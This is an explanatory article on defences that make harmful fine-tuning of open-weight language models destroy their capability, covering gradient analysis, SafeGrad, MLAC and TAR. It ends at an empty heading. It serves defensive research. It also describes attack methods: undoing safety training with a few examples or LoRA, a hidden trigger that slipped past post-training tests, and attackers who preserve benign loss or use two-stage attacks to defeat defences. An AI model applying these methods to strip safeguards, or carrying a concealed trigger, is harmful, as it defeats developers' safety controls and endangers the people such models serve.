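# Training methods that make harmful fine-tuning damage a model instead of improving it

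## Harmful fine-tuning and defences built in before it happens

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on harmful examples so that it complies with harmful requests. It takes little data or money, and since 2023 researchers have looked for ways to protect models before it happens. One family of these defences sets the model's weights so that harmful training ruins its general ability, while ordinary fine-tuning still works. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) traces the idea to a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues. Most methods that apply it to large language models (SDD, CTRAP, SEAM, Token Buncher) date from 2025 or later.

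### Loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model computes, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, written together as $\theta$. Training needs some measure of how badly the model does on a set of examples, and that measure is the loss. For prompts $u_i$ paired with target answers $a_i$, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target answer, averaged over the $m$ examples:

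$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid u_i)$$

A model that finds the target answers very likely has a loss near zero. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way in small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Attackers in published experiments mostly use values between $10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$. A defence that works at one end of this range can behave quite differently at the other. Each step uses a batch of examples, and one full pass through the data is an epoch.

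Supervised fine-tuning is this same procedure, run on a fairly small set of prompts and answers, starting from a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. In *Alpaca*, for example, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on 52,000 instructions with answers. The training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as a commercial one of the time.

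LoRA makes fine-tuning even cheaper. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, which Wang and colleagues used for their LoRA attacks, the two added matrices have 65,536 entries in total.

Developers train models to refuse in the same way, by fine-tuning them on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model does, so anyone who can train those weights further can remove it.

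### What ten examples did in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little harmful fine-tuning it takes to make a model unsafe. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five epochs, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests that did not overlap with the training examples. The share of answers that got the worst possible rating was 1.8% before the attack and 88.8% after it. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five weight updates on ten examples, and to 80.3% when fifty examples were used.

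The attack generalised from ten examples to eleven categories of harm. Ten examples cannot teach a model much about so many categories, so the knowledge must have been there already, and the attack only made the model more ready to use it. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training of this kind makes "relatively surface-level changes". Larger models were no harder to attack. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for under $200 in computing.

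GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but open-weight models are now much more capable. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best ones are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model slated for open release. It completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, though on average it got much less far than the leading US models.

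### Who controls the training

A fine-tuning service keeps the weights on the vendor's machines. The customer uploads examples, the vendor trains a private copy, and the customer gets access to that copy. An attacker using such a service controls very little besides the data. When Qi and colleagues ran their experiments, the number of epochs was the only setting OpenAI let customers change.

The vendor, for its part, can intervene before, during and after the training, though Qi and colleagues found holes at every stage:

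- OpenAI's filter on uploads let through all 100 of their openly harmful examples. GPT-4, when they asked it to judge the same examples, flagged every one. But ten examples with nothing explicitly harmful in them got past every filter they tried, and pushed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers to 87.3%.
- Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut that rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above where the model began.
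- Testing the finished model can miss a hidden trigger. One of their models gave worst-rated answers to 4.2% of plain prompts and to 63.3% of prompts that carried the trigger.

When a model has open weights, anyone can download them, and none of these checks apply. The attacker chooses the data, the loss, the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into steps), the learning rate and the number of steps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out in August 2026 that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open model GLM-5.2, can guard the version it hosts but not copies that people run on their own hardware. Some developers plan for such attacks. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's own open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and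 cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might get out of it.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort defences by whether they act during alignment (the safety training done before release), during fine-tuning, or afterwards as repair. A developer who releases the weights publicly controls only the alignment stage. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, stress that the defender acts only once, while the attacker can study the released weights first and controls every later update. The defender cannot win by training for longer, because the attacker chooses a training budget afterwards.

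Wang and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on alignment-stage defences assumed that fine-tuning happens through a service. Defences that work well in that setting may not work against an attacker who can freely change the learning rate.

### Two ways to spoil an attack

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests competently, so one that complies but can no longer write coherent text is no use to them. Wang and Luan's definition of the attack therefore requires both unsafe behaviour and nearly unchanged performance on benign tasks.

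So a defence can try to break either of two conditions. The harmful loss is the model's loss on harmful prompts paired with compliant answers, and the capability loss is its loss on ordinary tasks. A resistance defence tries to keep the harmful loss high however long the attacker trains, so that the model keeps refusing. A self-destruction defence lets the harmful loss fall but makes the capability loss rise with it, until the model collapses, meaning that its output becomes useless for any task. Zloczower and colleagues, who also classify defences by the form of their training loss, call resistance "anchoring". SEAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines resistance and self-destruction.

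Wang and colleagues argue that resistance defences make an attack harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data. Gradient steps on that data still reduce harmful loss, so an attacker can succeed by using a higher learning rate or more examples. Self-destruction aims to make the same steps also increase loss on ordinary tasks, so that a stronger attack does more damage to the model.

When a model's weights are open, a collapse sets the attacker back by only one training run, because they still have the original download and can try again with gentler settings or different data. Some attackers may also need only a narrow skill and could tolerate a good deal of damage to the model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues leave for future work attacks that aim at one harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities.

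The defence also has to leave the model intact when the fine-tuning is harmless. If a hospital damaged the model by fine-tuning it on its own paperwork, few people would want to use the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a fine-tuning score, which is the model's accuracy after training on harmless tasks such as school mathematics problems.

### Measuring harm and capability

Every experiment in this field needs at least two numbers. The harmfulness score comes from a judge model that reads answers to harmful prompts and rates them, and the scales differ a good deal:

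- Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and also reported the share of answers that got a 5.
- Zloczower and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request.
- Wang and colleagues use a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers and report its average output on a scale of 0 to 100.

A successful attack on an undefended model appears as 4.75 in the first paper, about 0.53 on one of the models in the second, and close to 80 in the third, so the raw numbers can't be meaningfully compared across papers.

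The capability score is more uniform. Both Zloczower and colleagues and Wang and colleagues average a model's accuracy on four public tests: MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and ARC-Easy (school science). Most of the questions have four options, so guessing scores roughly 25%. An undefended Llama-2-7b scores 51.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests, only about 26 points above guessing. The measure is therefore coarse, and Zloczower and colleagues, whose version has 600 questions, call theirs a proxy.

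The harmful examples nearly always come from *BeaverTails*, a dataset that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built for safety training and content moderation. The larger of its two releases has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs, of which 99,734 are distinct, because several crowdworkers labelled each one. They cover 16,851 prompts and 14 categories of harm, from privacy violation to terrorism. About 55% of the labelled pairs are marked "unsafe", and the crowdworkers agreed on that label about 82% of the time. For the smaller release, Alpaca-7B, a model trained by Taori and colleagues, answered prompts that people had written to provoke chatbots. Its answers average 61 words. Short answers from a weak 2023 model contain little expertise, so fine-tuning on them mostly teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. A high harmfulness score afterwards is therefore stronger evidence that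 the model is willing to help than that it has dangerous skills.

Defenders also use BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues, for example, prepared their models with 4,000 of its harmful pairs and by default attacked them with 1,000 others. Drawing both sets from the same dataset is convenient but probably favours the defence, because a real attacker's data could look quite different.

The standard dataset for ordinary fine-tuning is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers used to train the model of the same name. Taori and colleagues started from 175 examples written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate the rest for under $500. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 of these to represent the benign tasks that harmful training should damage. But fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo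 on Alpaca for one epoch, its share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The training a defence should penalise is therefore harder to separate from the training it should permit than the dataset names suggest.

### Refusals and gibberish

A low harmfulness score after an attack has two very different explanations. The model may still be refusing, or it may have stopped making sense. Results from Wang and colleagues on Llama-2-7b, with and without SEAM, show both:

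| Model | Attack's learning rate | Harmfulness (0–100) | Capability (%) | Answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | Compliant |
| Undefended | $10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | Compliant |
| SEAM | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 3.1 | 42.7 | Fluent refusals |
| SEAM | $10^{-4}$ | 0.2 | 25.8 | Word salad |

Only the capability column clearly separates the two SEAM rows. Both look successful on harmfulness, and the second looks slightly better because the judge looks for harmful content, and a string of stray articles and commas contains even less of it than a polite refusal. The model that scores 42.7% on capability has lost about nine points but still works, and its owner could keep training it to try to wear down the refusals, whereas the model that scores 25.8% performs at about chance level.

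Such output can be hard to label, even for the people running the experiment. Wang and colleagues print two incoherent answers that the SEAM model gave after the attack at the higher learning rate. The answer to a question about poisons is tagged "Harmful", while the answer to a question about cracking a game is tagged "Harmless". They use a firmer rule for the scores, counting a model as compromised only if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its capability stays above 30%. An attacked model with a harmfulness of 60 and a capability of 26% therefore counts as a success for the defence.

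## How training on harmful data changes performance on benign tasks

Harmful fine-tuning normally does little damage to a model's capabilities. When Wang and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-2-7b, the model lost its refusals, but its capability score fell by less than two points. A self-destruction defence has to make that drop larger. Working out how a single training step on harmful data changes the benign loss (the capability loss of the previous section) helps show what this requires.

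### The effect of one small step

Write $g_a$ for the harmful gradient, $g_b$ for the benign gradient and $L_b$ for the benign loss. The attacker's step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta g_a$. For a small step, the change in benign loss is each entry of $g_b$ times the movement of its weight, summed over all the weights:

$$L_b(\theta') - L_b(\theta) \approx g_b\cdot(\theta'-\theta) = -\eta\,(g_a\cdot g_b)$$

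The dot product $g_a\cdot g_b$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and their cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) uses the same first-order rule to estimate how training a language model on one example changes its loss on another.

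Suppose that the harmful gradient has length 2, the benign gradient has length 1, and $\eta = 0.01$:

| Cosine | $g_a\cdot g_b$ | Change in benign loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | +0.01 |

The harmful loss falls by about 0.04 in all three cases, because that change depends only on the length of $g_a$. With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker also gets a slightly better general model. With a cosine of −0.5, the loss on ordinary answers rises by 0.01 for every 0.04 that the harmful loss falls.

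The rule is symmetric, since a step on benign data also changes the harmful loss by $-\eta\,(g_a\cdot g_b)$. Experiments on how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals are therefore also evidence about how harmful fine-tuning affects benign performance. When the two gradients are opposed, a customer who trains only on benign data still lowers the benign loss, to first order, and raises the harmful loss. This is why a defence might be able to make harmful fine-tuning damage a model while still allowing benign fine-tuning.

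All this assumes that the step follows the gradient exactly. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, which can reverse the result. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients $g_a = (10, 1)$ and $g_b = (-1, 5)$. The dot product is −5, so a plain gradient step raises the benign loss by $5\eta$. But if the optimiser moves both weights by the same amount $\eta$, as AdamW roughly does on its first step, the benign loss falls by $4\eta$. Opposed gradients therefore don't guarantee damage, even on the first step, unless the defender has accounted for the attacker's optimiser.

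### Larger steps and longer training

The first-order rule treats the benign loss as a flat slope. Adding the next term takes account of its curvature:

$$L_b(\theta') - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(g_a\cdot g_b) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_a^\top H_b\, g_a$$

$H_b$ is the Hessian of the benign loss, a table of how fast each entry of its gradient changes as each weight changes. If the curvature along the attacker's direction is $\kappa$, the new term in the example above is $0.0002\kappa$. At $\kappa = 50$ it adds 0.01 to the benign loss. This cancels the improvement at cosine 0.5, doubles the damage at −0.5, and causes damage at cosine 0, where the first-order rule predicts none. Making the learning rate ten times larger multiplies the first-order term by ten and the new term by a hundred. An attack with a high enough learning rate can therefore damage a model even if its harmful and benign gradients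 were never opposed.

During longer training, both gradients change as the weights move. The total change in benign loss is roughly the sum of $-\eta\,(g_a\cdot g_b)$ over all the steps, with both gradients recomputed at each step. The defender knows the gradients at the released weights, but later in the attacker's training, a benign loss that rose at first may level off and fall again.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse this drift for the reverse case, in which someone fine-tunes a safe model on a harmless task. They write $g$ for the gradient of the task's loss and expand the path of the weights:

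$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

Here $t$ measures the amount of training. The first term moves the weights in a straight line, and the second bends their path because the gradient changes during training. Suppose safety depends on a few sensitive directions in weight space and $g$ starts at right angles to them. The first term then does no damage, but the second can still move the weights along those directions, by a distance that grows with $t^2$. Damage to safety grows with the square of that distance, and so with $t^4$. On this account, doubling a short training run multiplies the damage by sixteen, which could look like a sudden failure.

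The theorem assumes a model that starts out exactly optimal at its safety behaviour, and it covers only early training. Experiments on models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights support parts of this account. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, and the overlap between a model's weight changes and those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones under full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bend itself, which they consider to require too much computation at present, so the fourth-power law remains a prediction. Even without the full theorem, a cosine measured at the released weights describes only the attacker's first step, so a defender who relies on it needs separate evidence about later steps.

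### Steps that lower both losses

Even at the released weights, opposed gradients leave an attacker some room. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two gradients scaled to length 1, with cosine $c$, and consider a step in the direction $d = -(a+b)$. Then

$$a\cdot d = b\cdot d = -(1+c)$$

This is negative whenever $c$ is greater than −1, so the step lowers both losses. The direction becomes zero only when $c = -1$. The benign gradient is then a negative multiple of the harmful one, and any step that lowers one loss raises the other. So, if neither gradient is zero, some step lowers both losses to first order unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

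An attacker can still lower both the harmful and the benign loss when their gradients are strongly opposed, but progress is slower. Scaled to length 1, the step that does this lowers each loss at $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times the fastest possible rate, where $c$ is the cosine between the gradients. That is half speed at a cosine of −0.5, 22% at −0.9 and 7% at −0.99. Opposed gradients thus penalise an attacker who follows the harmful gradient alone, but only slow down one who also trains to preserve ordinary performance. Since anyone with open weights can choose the training loss, a test of such a defence should include both kinds of attacker.

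In practice, gradients are also far from exactly opposed. They vary from batch to batch, and in models with billions of weights most cosines are tiny. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares training gradients with the direction that leads back from an aligned model to its pretrained version. Across all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006, even where there was a significant correlation. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so a cosine as small as 0.006 can still reflect a real relationship, and it can matter over enough steps.

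### What benign fine-tuning does to refusals

Because the rule is symmetric, we can also learn about the two gradients in ordinary models from benign fine-tuning, which often weakens refusals. If benign examples weaken refusals by lowering the harmful loss, the examples that weaken them most should be those whose gradients are most similar to the harmful gradient.

He and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially complied with none of their 520 harmful requests. It complied with 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca, and with 66.5% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by their gradients. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples had about the same effect (65.8%). Many of the examples chosen by gradient were lists or mathematics problems.

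Similarity to the harmful gradient was not enough to identify the benign examples that damage safety. When He and colleagues ranked examples by that alone, the 100 least similar did slightly more damage than the 100 most similar (53.1% against 46.6%). The ranking worked only once they also subtracted each example's similarity to the gradient for refusing the same harmful requests. The bottom 100 then gave 3.8%. The gradients for complying and refusing probably share a lot, such as the effect of the prompt itself, so a raw dot product between a harmful and a benign gradient also measures similarity unrelated to safety. The subtraction removes this shared part.

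Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, doubt that gradients explain most of the effect. When they trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Choosing the 100 examples least similar to the harmful gradient reduced the damage but left much of it, with rates of 53% to 55% across three versions of the model, against 63% to 83% for random examples. A second selection method gave rates of 62% to 71%, in one case higher than random.

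The researchers think harmless training disturbs the last layers of the network, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is limited evidence, because the final layer's state very nearly determines the next word anyway. Stronger evidence is that ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% after the 100-example run. If training had erased the model's grasp of which requests are harmful, so few examples would be unlikely to restore it.

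In the same experiments, full fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, reduced the undefended Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, which is close to guessing. The model kept more of its ability on the other tests, so this was not a complete collapse. A drop in capability after an attack is therefore evidence for a self-destruction defence only if an undefended model keeps its capability after the same training.

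### Whether harmful answers depend on separate weights

If harmful and ordinary answers relied on quite different weights, their gradients would overlap little and their dot product would be near zero. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for such weights by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero and seeing what the model can no longer do.

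They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, of 14 and 32 billion weights. First they disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then gave every weight $W$ a score, its value times its gradient, averaged over those answers:

$$I(W) = W\cdot\nabla_W L$$

Zeroing a weight is a step of $-W$, so to first order it changes the loss by about $-I(W)$, and a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues computed similar scores on 412 Alpaca examples, ignoring the sign, and kept any weight that mattered for those examples. That left between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the model's weights to prune, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

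Pruning so few weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even in models whose refusals had been disabled. These models often produced repetitive nonsense in reply to harmful requests while keeping most of their general ability. Weights found from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech, and they overlapped very little with the weights behind answers to trivia questions. Two controls make the result more credible:

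- Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect.
- Pruning the weights behind factual recall damaged factual and harmful answers together, so the method does not separate just any ability from the rest.

The separation seems to come largely from safety training. When pruning was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most five points, it cut harmfulness by 92% in the safety-trained Llama model and by 48% in its pretrained version.

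Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, for one epoch with LoRA. StrongREJECT then rated their replies to harmful requests:

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

Benign fine-tuning apparently weakens refusals much more than it rebuilds the ability to write harmful answers. The protection is uneven, and for the largest model the difference is not much bigger than the variation between runs. Pruning also increased refusals of harmless requests near the boundary with harmful ones. The pruned Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the lost ability to write harmful answers, although some of the new answers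 had the form of harmful advice without usable content. The pruned weights are necessary for the original behaviour, but other weights can partly replace them.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five models and found no set of weight directions that affected only safety. They compared aligned models with their pretrained versions to find the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed those directions from the resulting weight changes. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced accuracy on mathematics.

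The two findings are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at broad directions that combine many weights, an approach that could easily miss a few tens of thousands of individual weights. Model size may also matter. Ponkshe and colleagues used models with one to seven billion weights, and Orgad and colleagues found no separation in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and a separation with a substantial tradeoff at 7 billion.

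Neither study measures the cosine between harmful and benign gradients. Fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights slightly, and their combined effect on the dot product can outweigh the effect of the few weights that pruning identifies. If the separation carries over to gradients, it mostly helps the attacker, since a cosine near zero means that harmful training does not affect general ability. A self-destruction defence would then have to create a link between harmful and benign gradients that safety training had partly removed. It might not need many examples to estimate the direction of the harmful gradient. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients that restore refusals lie in a small number of directions, and that one example's gradient closely resembles that of a whole batch. The harmful gradient could well be similar, but that result does not establish it.

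### Removing a conflict with SafeGrad

A fine-tuning service can act on gradients directly, because it computes every step itself. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, assume that a customer uploads ordinary examples with some harmful ones mixed in. The vendor holds 100 safety examples. At each step it computes the customer's gradient $g_u$ and the gradient $g_s$ of a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmful prompts. If their dot product is negative, following the customer's gradient would weaken safety, and the vendor removes the part responsible:

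$$g_u' = g_u - k\,g_s, \qquad k = \frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{g_s\cdot g_s}$$

The corrected gradient $g_u'$ is at right angles to $g_s$, so a step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. This correction is known as gradient surgery. The vendor then adds the safety gradient, with a weight $\rho$ that is normally 1, and takes a step against $g_u' + \rho\,g_s$. For example, if the customer's gradient $g_u$ has length 2, $g_s$ has length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.5, their dot product is −1 and the correction adds $g_s$ once. The corrected gradient then has length 1.73, which is 87% of the length of $g_u$.

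Yi and colleagues measured milder conflicts, with a cosine of 0.02 for purely benign data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. They tested their method on Gemma-3-4B, using a sentiment task with 5% to 25% harmful examples. On average, a safety classifier flagged 4.0% of the model's answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, compared with 49.4% after plain fine-tuning and 11.7% for the best rival method. Accuracy on the task was 93.7%, against 94.3%. Results on two other tasks and two other models were similar. The main drawback is greater use of graphics memory, which rose from 7.3 to 27.7 gigabyte-hours.

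It is less clear that the surgery accounts for most of the effect. The projection removes only about 1% of the gradient's length at a cosine of −0.16, so even a wholly harmful update passes through almost intact. The added safety gradient, which pulls the model back toward safety at every step, may well contribute more. The choice of safety loss also matters. With ten safety examples, matching the original model's full range of output probabilities left 4.6% of answers unsafe, while ordinary training on refusals left 31.5%. A run with the better loss and no projection would show what the surgery adds, but Yi and colleagues varied only the loss, its weight and the number of safety examples.

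### Creating a conflict before release

A self-destruction defence is meant to make the harmful and benign gradients conflict, and the defender has to build that conflict into the weights before release. SEAM, for example, includes a loss term that rewards a negative cosine similarity between the two gradients. SafeGrad instead removes a conflict between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient, and it works only while the vendor controls the training. Because the defender can't correct anything after release, the optimiser, the curvature and the later training steps matter much more for a self-destruction defence than for SafeGrad.

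To first order, the damage from a harmful training step is the learning rate times the lengths of the harmful-loss and benign-loss gradients times the negative cosine of the angle between them. Raising the learning rate therefore increases the damage proportionally, whereas it often helps an attacker against resistance defences such as Booster.

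## Training against a simulated attacker with MLAC and TAR

Researchers built the first self-destructing models by running the attack thousands of times and adjusting the starting weights after each run so that the next attack would work less well. This method did not rely on opposed gradients. Several later defences use the same procedure, though some use it for a quite different purpose.

### Where the term comes from

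Five Stanford researchers introduced the term in a short workshop paper, *Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022). Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) expanded the work under the same title for AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, which published it in 2023. By then Meta's Llama model had leaked online, although Meta had given it only to approved users. Henderson and colleagues expected the weights of powerful models to become generally available eventually, so that licences, export controls and restricted access would need a final safeguard in the weights themselves.

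They called their proposal task blocking. The developer picks a harmful task in advance and trains the model so that an attacker would do no better starting from it than starting from random weights. For an attacker with $n$ examples, the model's advantage is

$$E_n(\theta) = \max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $D_n$ is the attacker's data, $F$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker has the resources to try, $M$ is performance on the harmful task, and $\theta^r$ is a random set of weights for the same network. If the attacker's best run reaches 75% accuracy starting from the released weights and 60% starting from random ones, the attacker's advantage is 15 points. If the model is perfectly blocked, the advantage is zero or less.

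An attacker with plenty of data may succeed even when training from random weights, in which case starting from a pretrained model mainly saves computing time. Henderson and colleagues defined a second measure for this case, the computation saved in reaching a given level of performance, but did not test it.

### How MLAC works

Their method is MLAC, short for meta-learned adversarial censoring. Meta-learning normally searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. MLAC searches for starting weights from which one particular task is hard to learn. Each round of its training has four steps:

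1. Copy the current weights and train the copy on the harmful task for $K$ steps, giving the attacked weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. This is the inner loop, which stands in for the attacker.
2. Measure the harmful loss $\ell^h$ at each of those points, on examples the copy has not trained on.
3. Measure the loss $\ell^d$ on the desired task at the original weights.
4. Change the original weights to lower the desired loss and raise the average harmful loss after the attack. This is the outer loop.

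The outer loop therefore minimises

$$\ell^d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^h(\theta_k)$$

The minus sign rewards starting weights from which the simulated attacker ends up performing poorly on the harmful task. With $K=0$, the method would only remove information about that task from the released weights, as the older technique of adversarial censoring does, without accounting for what an attacker could relearn.

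MLAC also trains the simulated attacker, adjusting its learning rate and output layer to minimize the harmful loss, because a weak attacker would be easy to beat. A binary classifier that is always wrong has a very high loss, but an attacker can make it perfect by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore finds the best rescaling of the classifier's outputs before measuring its harmful loss, which improved blocking slightly.

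### Professions without gender

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Henderson and colleagues wanted a model that could identify professions but could not easily learn to identify gender. They used BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's 2018 model BERT, which researchers mostly use to classify text. Pronouns made gender far too easy to identify, since even a network with random weights passed 90% accuracy after ten examples, so the researchers replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their".

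After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, the researchers attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies. Each attacker could try 50 combinations of settings, train for up to 1,000 steps, and use the whole evaluation set to pick the best result, which a real attacker could not do. The researchers repeated the search six times with different data.

At every dataset size, the attacker identified gender about as well starting from the MLAC model as starting from random weights. Adversarial censoring had no visible effect. Simulating 16 steps was enough to block attacks of up to 1,000 steps, which is the most encouraging result in the paper. But pretraining never gave BERT-tiny a large advantage over random weights. The accuracies on the paper's charts run from about 55% to 80%, so the gap was at most about 25 points.

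The blocked model also learned professions from a few examples better than an ordinary BERT-tiny. But MLAC had already trained it on professions, so this shows only that blocking one task can leave another intact. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether the model could still learn harmless tasks outside its MLAC training. They also drew the attackers' biographies from the same collection as the defender's.

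### What "self-destructing" meant

In this work, a model self-destructs when its pretraining becomes worthless for the harmful task. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) explained that an attacker would then gain little compared with starting from scratch. The model's other abilities need not get worse. MLAC's objective includes the loss on the desired task before the attack but not after it, so an attacker who fails to train the model to classify gender could still have a good profession classifier.

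In the later sense of the term, a "self-destructing" model loses its general ability when it is fine-tuned for harm. MLAC does not do this, so Zloczower and colleagues class it as a resistance defence, even though the paper that introduced it is titled "Self-Destructing Models". Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction and note that MLAC does not tie the harmful objective to the benign one.

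The original aim is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Any useful language model writes fluently and knows a good deal about chemistry and computers. It will therefore have a large head start at writing harmful answers over a network with random weights, which can't write a sentence, unless the defender removes much of what makes the model useful. Classifying gender from short biographies didn't involve this conflict.

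### Carrying the method to language models

*Self-Destructing Models* left larger networks for future work. *SOPHON* (2024) applied a related idea to image classifiers and image generators, and reported that fine-tuning them for a restricted task took about as much work as training from scratch, or more. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) then built a version called TAR (tampering attack resistance) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights.

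TAR begins with a conventional safeguard. To block hazardous knowledge, for example, it trains the model to turn text about the subject into fixed random patterns of internal activity. On its own this safeguard is easy to undo, so a two-loop stage follows, with the objective

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

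The first term averages a tamper-resistance loss over simulated attacks. The second preserves the model's ability before any attack, by combining the usual loss on ordinary text with a penalty for moving the model's internal activity away from what it was before this stage. The two $\lambda$ values weight the terms.

For each subject, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six 64-step attacks that varied in data and learning rate. They added one kind, a two-stage attack, after it broke an earlier version of TAR. Training against it lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous questions after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also improved the average over all attacks, but the need to add it suggests that TAR depends heavily on which attacks the defender thinks of.

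### Choosing the loss after the attack

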